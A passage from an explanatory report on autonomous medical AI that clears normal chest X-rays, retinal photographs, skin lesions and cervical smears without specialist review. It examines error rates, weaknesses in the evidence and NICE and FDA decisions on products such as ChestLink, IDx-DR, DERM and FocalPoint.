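Vasilev, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (2025), reports that three AI products processed 575,549 preventive examinations and classified 54.8% as normal. Clinically significant errors occurred in 0.05% of all examinations. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues give the underlying counts in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (2026). Experts found 411 abnormal examinations among the 315,491 that the software had classified as normal, and about 290 of these errors were clinically significant.

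The 0.05% is a share of all examinations, including those the software sent to radiologists. Among the examinations it called normal, about one in 1,100 had a clinically significant error. At two million examinations a year, the 0.05% rate would mean about 1,000 such errors. Radiologists would also have missed some of these abnormalities, but the study did not measure how many.

#### Why the accuracy figures are too high

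The review by Vasilev and colleagues gives the Moscow software a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. These figures were calculated as if all 260,058 examinations that the software flagged were truly abnormal. The software's "not normal" category was very broad and included old injuries, signs of ageing and congenital differences. Such a broad category may be sensible for deciding what a radiologist should read, but the resulting figures are little evidence of how well the software detects disease.

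According to the city, doctors find no disease in 99% of fluorography examinations. If 1% of the people in the study had a clinically significant abnormality, that would be about 5,750 people, and missing 290 of them would mean a sensitivity of about 95%. The true number is unknown, but the estimated sensitivity depends strongly on what counts as abnormal.

The number of errors also depends on how well the experts checked. They were looking for roughly one abnormal examination in every 770 that software had already called normal. When abnormalities are this rare, the prevalence effect could lead readers to overlook some, so 411 is best treated as a minimum.

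#### What the software missed, and whether a second product would help

Of the 411 missed abnormalities, 266 were areas of clouded lung or small shadows. Either can be a sign of pneumonia, tuberculosis or cancer. Most of the missed shadows were fairly faint and no larger than 10 mm, but 12 were larger. The clouded areas were mostly in the lower lungs, where other structures make them harder to see.

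All three products had been set to a sensitivity of 100% on test cases, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but this did not guarantee the same result in the clinics.

Bazhin and colleagues then gave each missed case to a second product, to see whether two models could protect against misses as two readers do. The second product caught 130 of the 411 missed cases, including 74 of the clinically significant ones. A single product caught all 130, about a third of the 358 cases the other two had missed. One of the other two checked that product's own 53 misses and caught none.

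Requiring two products to agree would also reduce the number of examinations called normal by an estimated 15% to 20%. Bazhin and colleagues recommend this approach, but it would prevent only about a quarter of the clinically significant errors. The experiment shows that different models can make the same errors, so a second model is not necessarily an independent check.

Most of the researchers work at the Moscow centre that runs the city's AI programme. Their 2025 paper says the next step should be to change the rules so that software can lawfully work alone. The Moscow study therefore covers a very large supervised trial and doesn't show what happens once radiologists stop checking.

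### Where ChestLink is in use

The evidence from clinics using ChestLink comes mainly from its manufacturer, Oxipit. The company's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* describes Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Vilnius. ChestLink reports about 80% of the X-rays taken there for job applications, licences and similar health checks, and the examining doctor can act on the result immediately. However, payment rules still require radiologists to sign off every report.

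Oxipit does not give an error rate for these X-rays. Another Oxipit product compares radiologists' reports at the clinic with the AI's findings and produces about one alert every 30 to 60 days. This check can catch a radiologist's mistake, but it is a poor way to find X-rays that Oxipit's own software has wrongly cleared.

A second Lithuanian clinic, in Kaunas, uses ChestLink for health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The clinic performs 110,000 chest X-rays a year in total, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, but ChestLink may close far fewer.

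At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, staff tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* reports that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them at a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital has not moved to fully autonomous reporting, because a physician must still validate each result. An Oxipit press release about a Finnish study of primary care patients reports that ChestLink removed 36.4% of normal X-rays and missed no critical findings.

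Before ChestLink's commercial launch, Oxipit's chief executive told DOTmed that the pilot sites had seen no clinically relevant errors. This claim is hard to interpret without knowing the number of X-rays and how they were checked for errors. Even if a careful audit of 1,000 cleared X-rays found no such errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

#### When a radiologist still reads the X-ray later

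A polyclinic in Singapore began piloting a more cautious arrangement in January 2025. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes the pilot, in which a family doctor can act on an X-ray that the AI classifies as normal before a radiologist has read it. The radiologist's report follows by the next day, so a missed finding should delay the patient's care only briefly. Doctors who are unsure can ask for an earlier report.

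This makes results available sooner but does not reduce the number of readings. Showing radiologists an AI result may save them little time if they still have to read the X-ray. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which reading time fell by 1.5 seconds per X-ray, or 7.8 hours over 18,680 X-rays. The saving occurred only when the AI had found nothing.

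Without a human reading, hospitals also lose their usual way of finding errors. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals normally audit radiology by comparing reports, which is impossible when the software's report is the only one. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of cleared X-rays, but this is as laborious as it would be for mammograms. At the Moscow rate, radiologists would have to read about 11,000 X-rays to find ten clinically significant errors.

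Nash and colleagues also warn that a patient with a normal X-ray may still need further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend one, whereas an AI report based on the image alone may falsely reassure the patient's doctor. British radiation rules currently prevent hospitals from using such reports without a human evaluation.

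### Automated grading of retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but often has no symptoms while it is still treatable, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Software has graded some of these photographs for much longer than it has reported chest X-rays.

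Scotland's national programme introduced automated grading of retinal photographs in the early 2010s. The software checks whether the photographs are clear enough and looks for signs of disease. If the photographs are clear enough and it finds no disease, the patient returns to routine screening without a human looking at them. Photographs with signs of disease, or of poor quality, go to human graders.

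Philip, Fleming and colleagues (2007), in *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy*, had tested this approach on 6,722 Scottish patients. The software had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 67.4%, compared with 86.5% and 95.3% for manual grading. Like ChestLink, it was more sensitive than people but raised many more false alarms. It could still clear two thirds of the patients without disease, so in a programme where 70% of patients had no retinopathy, about half of all cases would close without a human grader.

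The sensitivity of 90.5% is lower than ChestLink's 99.1%, but it includes very mild retinopathy. At the time, the Scottish programme invited people with mild retinopathy back after a year, the same as people with none, so missing it would not have changed their care. Errors involving more advanced disease would have mattered far more. Plesner's second study made the same distinction for chest X-rays.

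#### American devices that make the referral decision

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for use in primary care. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening test in 12 months. No clinician needs to grade the photographs in either case. Other autonomous devices have followed, including EyeArt in 2020.

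*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR prospectively and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre supplied the reference standard, using more detailed images than the software received. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR identified 173 of them and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

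The device therefore cleared 71% of these patients, and about one in 23 of those cleared had disease that should have led to a referral. This error rate is less worrying than it would be for a one-time test, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next annual test offers another chance to find it. This protection depends on patients coming back, so it is much weaker in a service that loses track of them.

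#### Why retinal photographs are easier to automate

A retinal device of this kind checks for a single disease that has an established severity scale. Staff take standard views of the eye, and the software can prompt them to retake an unclear photograph. In the American trial, the device obtained usable images from 96% of participants. Each grade leads to a specific next step, such as another test in a year or a visit to a specialist.

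Chest X-ray software has to exclude dozens of conditions, some of them urgent. The same shadow may be harmless in one patient and alarming in another, and the next step often depends on why the doctor requested the X-ray. Preventive chest examinations are closer to retinal screening because most people examined are healthy and have no symptoms, which is probably why clinics in Lithuania and Moscow started with these examinations.

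A retinal device's result also covers only the disease it was designed to report. A patient cleared of diabetic retinopathy could still have another eye disease, such as glaucoma or a tumour, and a human grader might notice signs of it in the same photograph.

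## Skin cancer referrals discharged by AI in the NHS

Some NHS hospitals use software called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) to discharge patients from the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, in some cases without a dermatologist seeing the photographs. Unlike people who attend breast or retinal screening, these patients were referred because a doctor was worried about a lesion, and no programme will routinely invite them back.

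British dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year from general practitioners (GPs), according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. About 60% of the referrals, or 720,000, are urgent ones for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of those, or roughly 43,000, lead to a cancer diagnosis.

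### From the GP's referral to discharge

A GP worried about a patient's mole can refer the patient to a teledermatology service, where dermatologists assess skin from photographs. A photographer, nurse or healthcare assistant records the patient's history and consent, then photographs the mole with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin.

DERM cannot assess lesions that are wider than 15 mm, hidden by hair or tattoos, or located on the palms, soles or genitals or under the nails, among other exclusions listed in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023). About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside DERM's limits, according to data from Skin Analytics, the company that makes it.

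DERM labels each remaining lesion as one of three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma), one of two precancers, an atypical mole, or benign. It gives the most serious label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another label is more likely. It therefore labels a mole that is probably harmless as melanoma if the mole crosses the melanoma threshold.

If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with the result and advice to seek help if a lesion changes. If DERM gives any lesion another label or cannot assess it, a hospital dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy, an appointment or neither.

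In some services, a dermatologist does a second read of every case that DERM would discharge and can overturn the decision. Autonomous use has no second read, so it is a form of rule-out. DERM's certification permits use with or without the second read.

### NICE's conditional recommendation

In a draft research plan in August 2024, NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM. Stakeholders challenged the process, and a resolution panel decided that NICE's committee had not followed the framework for early value assessments. These assessments can allow the use of a promising technology while more evidence is collected. The panel concluded that the committee would have recommended DERM if it had followed the framework, so NICE changed its recommendation.

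NICE published its final guidance, HTE24, on 1 May 2025. It allows NHS teledermatology services to use DERM for three years, provided that Skin Analytics gathers further evidence. Services should monitor DERM's accuracy, and a healthcare professional should review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NICE will then decide whether to recommend DERM for routine use.

#### Accuracy compared with dermatologists

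The committee relied partly on two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Study | Compared with | Sensitivity for cancer: DERM, dermatologists | Specificity: DERM, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | Teledermatology | 94.0%, 97.0% | 73.3%, 71.9% |
| DERM-003 | Face-to-face assessment | 96.0%, 93.8% | 45.0%, 77.4% |

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reported DERM-005. Marsden, the contact author, worked at Skin Analytics. The published percentages and confidence intervals imply that the study included about 67 cancers, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to two cancers. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to dermatologists. The committee concluded only that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is weaker than the non-inferiority results in the breast screening trials.

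Skin Analytics also gave the committee its own service data, in which DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had a usable final outcome and had gone through a recent version of DERM in hospital care. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity was 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%. Among 100 patients with cancer, the second reader would catch about three of the five whom DERM missed.

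#### The cost case

DERM costs £30 per referral, plus £8.20 if NHS staff also review the case remotely. A second read by one of the company's dermatologists adds £17. The company's economic model suggested that autonomous DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face appointments, but NICE was less sure that it would be cost-effective compared with an established teledermatology service.

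That comparison depends on how many patients without cancer teledermatologists would clear if DERM weren't used. Estimates of their specificity range from 35%, in DERM pilot studies, to 84.3%, in a published review. Among 1,000 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, teledermatologists would therefore clear between 329 and 792 of the other 940. The company's model assumed a specificity of 42% for DERM, so DERM would clear about 395. But DERM's autonomous discharges take up none of the teledermatologists' time.

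NICE's external assessors estimated that autonomous DERM could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions referred to a dermatologist within the urgent pathway. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* puts the share of cases discharged lower, at about 30%. Some of these patients may still need care for another skin condition and so may move to a slower waiting list. NICE therefore asked for more evidence on whether DERM frees any capacity overall.

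### Results from Birmingham and West Suffolk

Thomas and colleagues reported how DERM performed at two NHS trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, between July 2021 and October 2022. The data came from Skin Analytics' own monitoring programme, and some of the researchers worked for the company. Consultant dermatologists working with Skin Analytics gave every discharge a second read.

The trusts switched versions of DERM in April 2022. Skin Analytics had set both versions to detect at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which are usually less dangerous.

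| | Version A, Birmingham | Version A, West Suffolk | Version B, Birmingham | Version B, West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 58 of 58 | 18 of 18 |
| Skin cancers labelled as some form of cancer | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 68 of 68 |
| Benign lesions labelled benign | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
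| Patients marked for discharge, as a share of those assessed | 1,393 (26.8%) | 168 (17.8%) | 1,486 (41.2%) | 297 (25.4%) |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 502 | 81 | 588 | 146 |
| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Version B labelled two basal cell carcinomas as a precancer, but neither was missed, because that label still sent them to a dermatologist. None of the 248 cancers in the version B data got a benign label.

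Version B cleared many more benign lesions, but DERM also referred a smaller share of all the lesions that needed referral. That share fell from 93.4% to 87.4% in Birmingham and from 94.9% to 89.5% in West Suffolk. Sensitivity for cancer alone would not show this change, because it leaves out lesions that are precancerous or atypical but not cancer. Version B labelled 123 of the 770 such lesions benign, or about one in six.

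The value of the second read also depended on the AI version. With version A, second readers sent 583 cases to hospital dermatologists, who found 12 cancers. With version B, they sent 734 cases to hospital dermatologists, who found none. Second readers overturned about 41% of version B's proposed discharges, so the second read removed much of the saving in dermatologists' time.

#### How the services looked for missed cancers

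Besides the second read, Thomas and colleagues looked for discharged patients who later returned with the same lesion and a biopsy that showed cancer. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert was to investigate any such case, but the researchers found none for either version. They reported a sensitivity of 100% for the whole service "to date", counting a cancer as missed only if the patient returned within six months of discharge.

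This is a weak test because a patient whose cancer grew slowly might not return within six months, and one who went to a different hospital might not appear in the local records. A benign result may also reassure a patient enough to delay another visit. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using England's national cancer registry as a data source, which could help find these patients.

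Even if perfect follow-up confirmed that none of the 1,783 patients whom version B marked for discharge had cancer, the true rate among such patients could still be as high as about one in 600.

#### The autonomous service

In December 2024, an NHS teledermatology service began using DERM autonomously after two years of working with Skin Analytics. Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas report in *AI03 Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* that the service evaluated 10,737 cases, with a sensitivity of 97.3% for all skin cancers and a specificity of 74.0% for benign lesions. Patients with darker skin still had a second opinion from a consultant, but it is unclear whether any other patients did.

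If 6% of the 10,737 patients had cancer, a sensitivity of 97.3% would mean that DERM mislabelled about 17 cancers, though it might still have referred some of them as precancers. This sensitivity could also be too high, because a service without a second read may never learn of some cancers that DERM missed. Removing the second read can therefore raise the measured sensitivity even if DERM misses just as many cancers.

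### Why the evidence is weaker than in mammography

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned patients to services with and without DERM, as MASAI did with AI-supported mammography. NICE's plan proposes comparing services that use DERM with similar ones that do not, or comparing the same service before and after it adopts DERM, but does not include a randomised trial. Both proposed designs have the same weaknesses as PRAIM and ASSURE.

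The reference standard is also weaker. Dermatologists rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so Thomas and colleagues accepted a dermatologist's opinion as the final diagnosis for lesions not known to be cancer. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist's judgement was the reference diagnosis for lesions without a biopsy. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, it would count as a correct benign result. In breast screening, interval cancers and the next screening round eventually reveal many such shared mistakes.

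The images also vary, because staff with different training take the photographs by hand and can choose a poor angle or photograph the wrong lesion. An audit in the study by Thomas and colleagues found that staff had taken a few images with an unapproved type of dermoscope. Even in mammography, which is more standardised, a scanner upgrade in Scotland more than doubled a model's recall rate. Services that rely on other staff may therefore not match the good results of services with trained medical photographers.

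Much of the evidence also comes from the manufacturer. Edge Health, a consultancy that NHS England commissioned, wrote in *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) that a lack of independently assessed data had held back autonomous use. Edge Health compared DERM with dermatologists on negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are free of melanoma. According to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, the analysis covered 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas. Clearing lesions at random from that set would already give a negative predictive value of 97.5%.

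In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Skin Cancer*, the government said that DERM distinguishes benign from cancerous lesions with "nearly 99.7% accuracy". This figure may be a negative predictive value. It cannot be overall accuracy, because DERM flags more than a quarter of benign lesions.

### People with black or brown skin

Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, where types 5 and 6 are brown and black skin. No participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. NICE noted that DERM had missed no cancers in the company's data on types 5 and 6, but considered the data too limited to show how well it works on these skin types.

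The study by Thomas and colleagues had confirmed diagnoses for 94 lesions in people with these skin types. They included one basal cell carcinoma and two precancers of different kinds, but no melanomas. DERM correctly referred all three, but three lesions are too few to estimate its sensitivity reliably. It labelled only 39 of 88 benign lesions as benign (44%), compared with 70% to 73% for version B overall. The less specific version A assessed about a third of the 94 lesions, which explains part of the gap, but DERM may also cause more needless referrals in this group.

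Collecting enough skin cancers in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups to measure DERM's sensitivity will be hard. Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% would take about 60 cancers with none missed. These groups account for less than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses. If the same share applies to cancers found through urgent referrals, there are at most about 215 such cases a year, and a study would need more than a quarter of them. Cancers on the palms and soles, which are relatively more common in these groups, would not count because DERM cannot assess them.

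NICE and NHS England therefore want a clinician to review every case in people with skin types 5 and 6 throughout the three years. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's platform can automatically send a clinician any such case that DERM would otherwise discharge. The company estimates that this affects 2% to 4% of patients and notes that services can decide locally how to apply NICE's advice.

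The safeguard works only if staff record skin type. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, where recording was optional, skin type was missing for 44% of lesions.

### The dermatologists' objection

The British Association of Dermatologists holds that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist, and it released a critical letter in December 2022. Skin Analytics wrote in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it was "extremely disappointed" and had tried for two years to contact the association. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Calls for AI roadmap as teledermatology set to become standard practice* reports that the association has since called for stronger regulation of AI and more training for staff.

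Clinical experts told NICE that patients who do not see a dermatologist might learn that a lesion is not cancer but not what it is or how to treat it, because DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion and does not diagnose inflammatory skin disease. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can also examine the rest of the skin and find a cancer that the GP did not notice, but the experts acknowledged that services were too busy for full-body examinations to be practical.

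In interviews with 21 patients offered DERM at four sites, most were satisfied, particularly with the speed, but some found it important that a professional had checked the result. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried that patients would not trust a discharge by software alone.

NICE responded that DERM did not appear to miss more cancers than dermatologists, and that services could reduce the remaining risk through monitoring, advice to patients and, where necessary, a second read. Supporters also argued that requiring a dermatologist's review has risks. In NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, NHS England cited data suggesting that up to 48% of skin cancers may be found through routine referrals, where patients wait longer. A clinician from the first British trust to use teledermatology for urgent skin cancer referrals said its well-established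 service still could not keep up, with more than 4,000 patients on its routine waiting list.

The disagreement is largely about whether the time DERM saves goes to patients who are waiting. A second read takes some of that time. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping the second read. At £17 each, £60,000 would pay for about 3,500 second reads. NHS England advises services to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how staff use DERM.

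### Results since May 2025

The best evidence on waiting times comes from *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The study used public data from 24 NHS trusts to track the share of patients with suspected cancer who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or the all-clear. Waiting times did not consistently improve after the trusts introduced an AI triage system, getting better at some trusts and worse at others.

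This result weakens the argument that hospitals should accept the risks of autonomous discharge because it will reliably shorten waits for cancer patients. The system may still save work. Trusts might have adopted it because referrals were rising, and a shortage of biopsy appointments could cancel out any time saved earlier in the pathway. The study also did not measure waits for routine appointments, where supporters expect much of the benefit.

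In March 2026, NICE revised its evidence plan but left its recommendation unchanged. It had classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology as essential for a future positive decision, but now classes it as supporting evidence. In the original plan, NICE had said this comparison could help show whether autonomous use was reliable and safe. Evidence on workload and on accuracy in people with skin types 5 and 6 remains essential, and services must now be studied both with and without a second read.

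Skin Analytics must tell NICE about any new safety concern as soon as possible, but NHS trusts have to help collect evidence only if they agree to. The three-year period ends in May 2028. In its ten-year health plan, as quoted by Skin Analytics, the government says AI triage "will be standard practice in dermatology pathways by 2028 to 2029", subject to NICE's approval.

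## Automated reading of cervical smears and tissue slides

Software was ruling out cases without a specialist's review long before DERM. In May 1998, American regulators allowed laboratories to use a machine that set some cervical smears aside without a person reading them. England's screening programme later approved its successor after a large trial.

Laboratory staff place a cervical smear, a sample of cells from the cervix, on a glass slide. A specialist called a cytoscreener searches the whole slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. There may be only a handful among many thousands. About nine slides in ten are normal.

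### AutoPap and "no further review"

The machine, AutoPap, was made by the American company NeoPath and was first approved only as a check on slides that technicians had already read as negative. NeoPath then applied to use it before any human reading, but an advisory panel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the application in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The company later submitted data from about 31,500 slides, and the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

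The approval, summarised in FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), let laboratories leave up to 25% of successfully processed slides with "no further review". It did not cover slides that laboratories had designated as high risk. AutoPap also had to select at least 15% of slides for a second human reading. Out of 1,000 slides, at most 250 would go unread and at least 150 would be read twice, so the total number of readings would fall by no more than about 100, unless the laboratory had already been reading some slides twice.

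After a merger, AutoPap became FocalPoint, sold by Becton Dickinson (BD). FocalPoint scans each slide and scores how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. The lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, go into the "no further review" category. The machine divides the rest into five ranked groups and marks 10 small areas, or fields of view, on each slide. A cytoscreener checks these fields and reads the whole slide only if one looks abnormal.

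The competing ThinPrep Imaging System works similarly, with 22 fields per slide. It does not rank slides, so it cannot select any to leave unread.

### The MAVARIC trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared both products with manual reading in Greater Manchester. The publicly funded trial included 72,837 women screened between 2006 and 2009. It randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to two separate readings, one manual and one machine-assisted. The worse of the two results determined the woman's care.

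The main outcome was the detection of CIN2+, which means moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer. Doctors diagnosed CIN2+ in 707 of the women whose slides had both readings.

| | With a machine's help | Manual reading |
|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ detected, of 707 | 608 | 660 |
| CIN3+ (severe changes or cancer) detected, of 404 | 361 | 379 |
| Specificity for CIN2+ | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Cost per CIN2+ detected | £2,892 | £2,838 |

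Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95), and its slightly higher specificity did not make up for this. Manual reading would have required about 250 more colposcopies, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification, to find 47 more cases of CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues considered roughly five colposcopies per additional case a worthwhile use of resources.

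Cytoscreeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but they found the work more monotonous. The cost per case detected was almost the same because the equipment was expensive. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing the machines.

#### The slides marked for no further review

The "no further review" category did much better. Every slide in it was also read manually, so the researchers could count the cases the laboratory would have missed by leaving these slides unread.

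| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | CIN2+ | Slides per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 457 |
| Group 5 (lowest risk of the rest) | 3,474 | 18 | 193 |
| Group 4 | 3,303 | 18 | 184 |
| Group 3 | 3,270 | 29 | 113 |
| Group 2 | 3,238 | 41 | 79 |
| Group 1 (highest risk) | 3,028 | 205 | 15 |

FocalPoint set aside 22% of the slides, which contained 10 (3.1%) of the CIN2+ cases. A random 22% would have contained about 70. The counts leave out 2,522 slides that were missing from storage. They also leave out most cases that the manual reader missed, because women whose results were all negative were rarely examined further.

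Eight of the 10 cases came from women who were not attending for routine screening, such as those having a repeat test after an earlier abnormality. These women accounted for only 829 of the 4,569 slides, a rate of about one case per 100 slides, compared with one in 1,870 among routine slides.

#### Why the two results differ

FocalPoint produced both the poor result for machine-assisted reading and the good result for unread slides, but the two results depend on different tasks. To set a slide aside, the machine only has to identify it as among the most clearly normal. In machine-assisted reading, it has to find the few abnormal cells on a difficult slide, and a person then has to recognise them.

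The second of these steps caused most of the errors. Reviewers re-examined 61 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading had detected and machine-assisted reading had missed. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the cytoscreener, who had not recognised them or had judged them less serious. In the other 15, the machine had marked the slide for no further review (six cases) or the reviewers saw no abnormality in the fields it had selected.

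The reviewers also looked at 39 of the interpretation errors in more detail. In nine, the fields contained few cells, and in seven, the abnormal cells were at the edge of a field. A cytoscreener who reads manually moves across the slide in overlapping fields, so cells at the edge of one field appear again in the next. Seeing only selected fields also makes it harder to compare a doubtful cell with the rest of the slide.

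The ThinPrep system left no slides unread, yet its relative sensitivity on routine samples was 0.92, close to FocalPoint's 0.90. Unread slides therefore cannot explain most of the loss of sensitivity.

### What the English programme decided

The English programme approved the "no further review" category on its own, without the machine-assisted reading of other slides. *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (Denton, Nuttall and colleagues, 2013) sets out the conditions.

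FocalPoint replaced the first full reading of these slides, but staff in English laboratories still had to look over each one quickly, a step called rapid review. Rapid review can identify slides with too few cells to assess, but in MAVARIC it would not have detected any of the four CIN3+ cases in this category.

The guide excluded women outside the screening ages of 25 to 64, because a change in the age mix could disrupt the machine's calibration. Unlike the American approval, it allowed samples from women with previous abnormal results and from colposcopy clinics. Denton and colleagues cited the MAVARIC trial in support, although most of the cases in its unread slides came from women who were not having a routine test.

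Many of the other conditions dealt with distribution shift, years before mammography services in Scotland and London encountered it:

- The manufacturer set the threshold using at least 1,000 consecutive slides from the laboratory, and repeated this every month.
- A change in staining or in how staff mounted the slides required a new calibration, as did a merger of two laboratories.
- If more than 25% of a batch scored below the threshold, only the lowest-scoring 25% could go unread.
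- If the unread share fell by five percentage points in three consecutive batches, for example from 23% to 18%, the laboratory had to request an investigation.
- Until a problem was resolved, the laboratory could not report slides as negative on the machine's word.

Laboratories also had to tell the distributor when publicity brought in many women from a high-risk age group. These rules could quickly reveal a change in the slides or in the women screened. But the share of slides set aside, like the recall rate in mammography, does not show how many cases the machine has missed.

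Leaving slides unread also saved money. In MAVARIC, reading those slides manually would have cost about £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ found. The programme withdrew the guide in January 2020.

### How HPV testing changed the task

Nearly all cervical cancers result from infection with high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV). All four British screening programmes now test every sample for the virus first, and cytologists mainly examine the positive ones, according to *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science, a professional body for laboratory staff.

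Like FocalPoint, the HPV test reduces the number of slides that people read, but on a larger scale. If a woman tests negative, usually nobody examines her cells. The remaining slides are fewer and much more likely to be abnormal, so leaving a quarter of them unread is less attractive.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 150 of them have CIN2+, and 1,500 test positive for HPV, including nearly all of the 150. If a machine sets aside the lowest-scoring quarter of slides and that quarter contains 3% of the cases, the results are:

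| | Slides to read | Slides set aside | Cases among them | Slides per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytology for everyone | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 or 5 | About 560 |
| Cytology after a positive HPV test | 1,500 | 375 | 4 or 5 | About 80 |

The number of missed cases is the same, but the laboratory saves only 375 readings instead of 2,500. The example also assumes that the machine ranks HPV-positive slides as well as it ranks slides from all women. Denton and colleagues excluded HPV-first pilots from the guide because nobody had evaluated FocalPoint in that setting.

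### Newer AI systems for cytology

Most recent work on AI cytology aims to make each reading faster. Hologic's Genius system scans the slide, and its AI model selects images of suspicious cells for a gallery. According to Hologic's instructions (2024), the gallery is unranked and the user must review every image in it. Genius is therefore closer to the machine-assisted reading in MAVARIC than to the "no further review" category.

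IBMS describes a model-based estimate of how much time Genius could save in England, where laboratories read about 479,000 slides a year. Average reading and reporting time would fall from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes per slide, saving 71,309 staff hours a year, or 69%. Laboratories need the time because they are short of staff, with 60 of 426 cytology posts vacant in a 2024 survey of England, Scotland and Wales.

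But the estimate assumes that Genius is as accurate as manual reading, which MAVARIC gives reason to test. Cytoscreeners in that trial also worked much faster with a machine, but they missed abnormal cells that it had shown them. Genius may not have the same problem, because it uses a newer model and displays the selected cells together. Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* reports that Genius was more sensitive than the comparison method for some grades of abnormality in a study of 1,994 slides.

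The estimate also leaves out the full time and cost of scanning, training and equipment. Scanning can also fail. CAP Today reported a test on 909 archived slides in which 21 failed at the first attempt and 13 could not be scanned at all, mostly because long storage had scratched them.

The IBMS wants the NHS to introduce such systems under controlled conditions, with trained staff remaining responsible for every result. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, provided a validation study shows it is non-inferior.

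Reading times measured with another product, AICyte, are similar to the English estimate. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, a pathologist averaged 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 seconds with AICyte. Only one pathologist was timed both ways, and the 485 cases were selected for a study of glandular-cell abnormalities, so times in routine work may differ.

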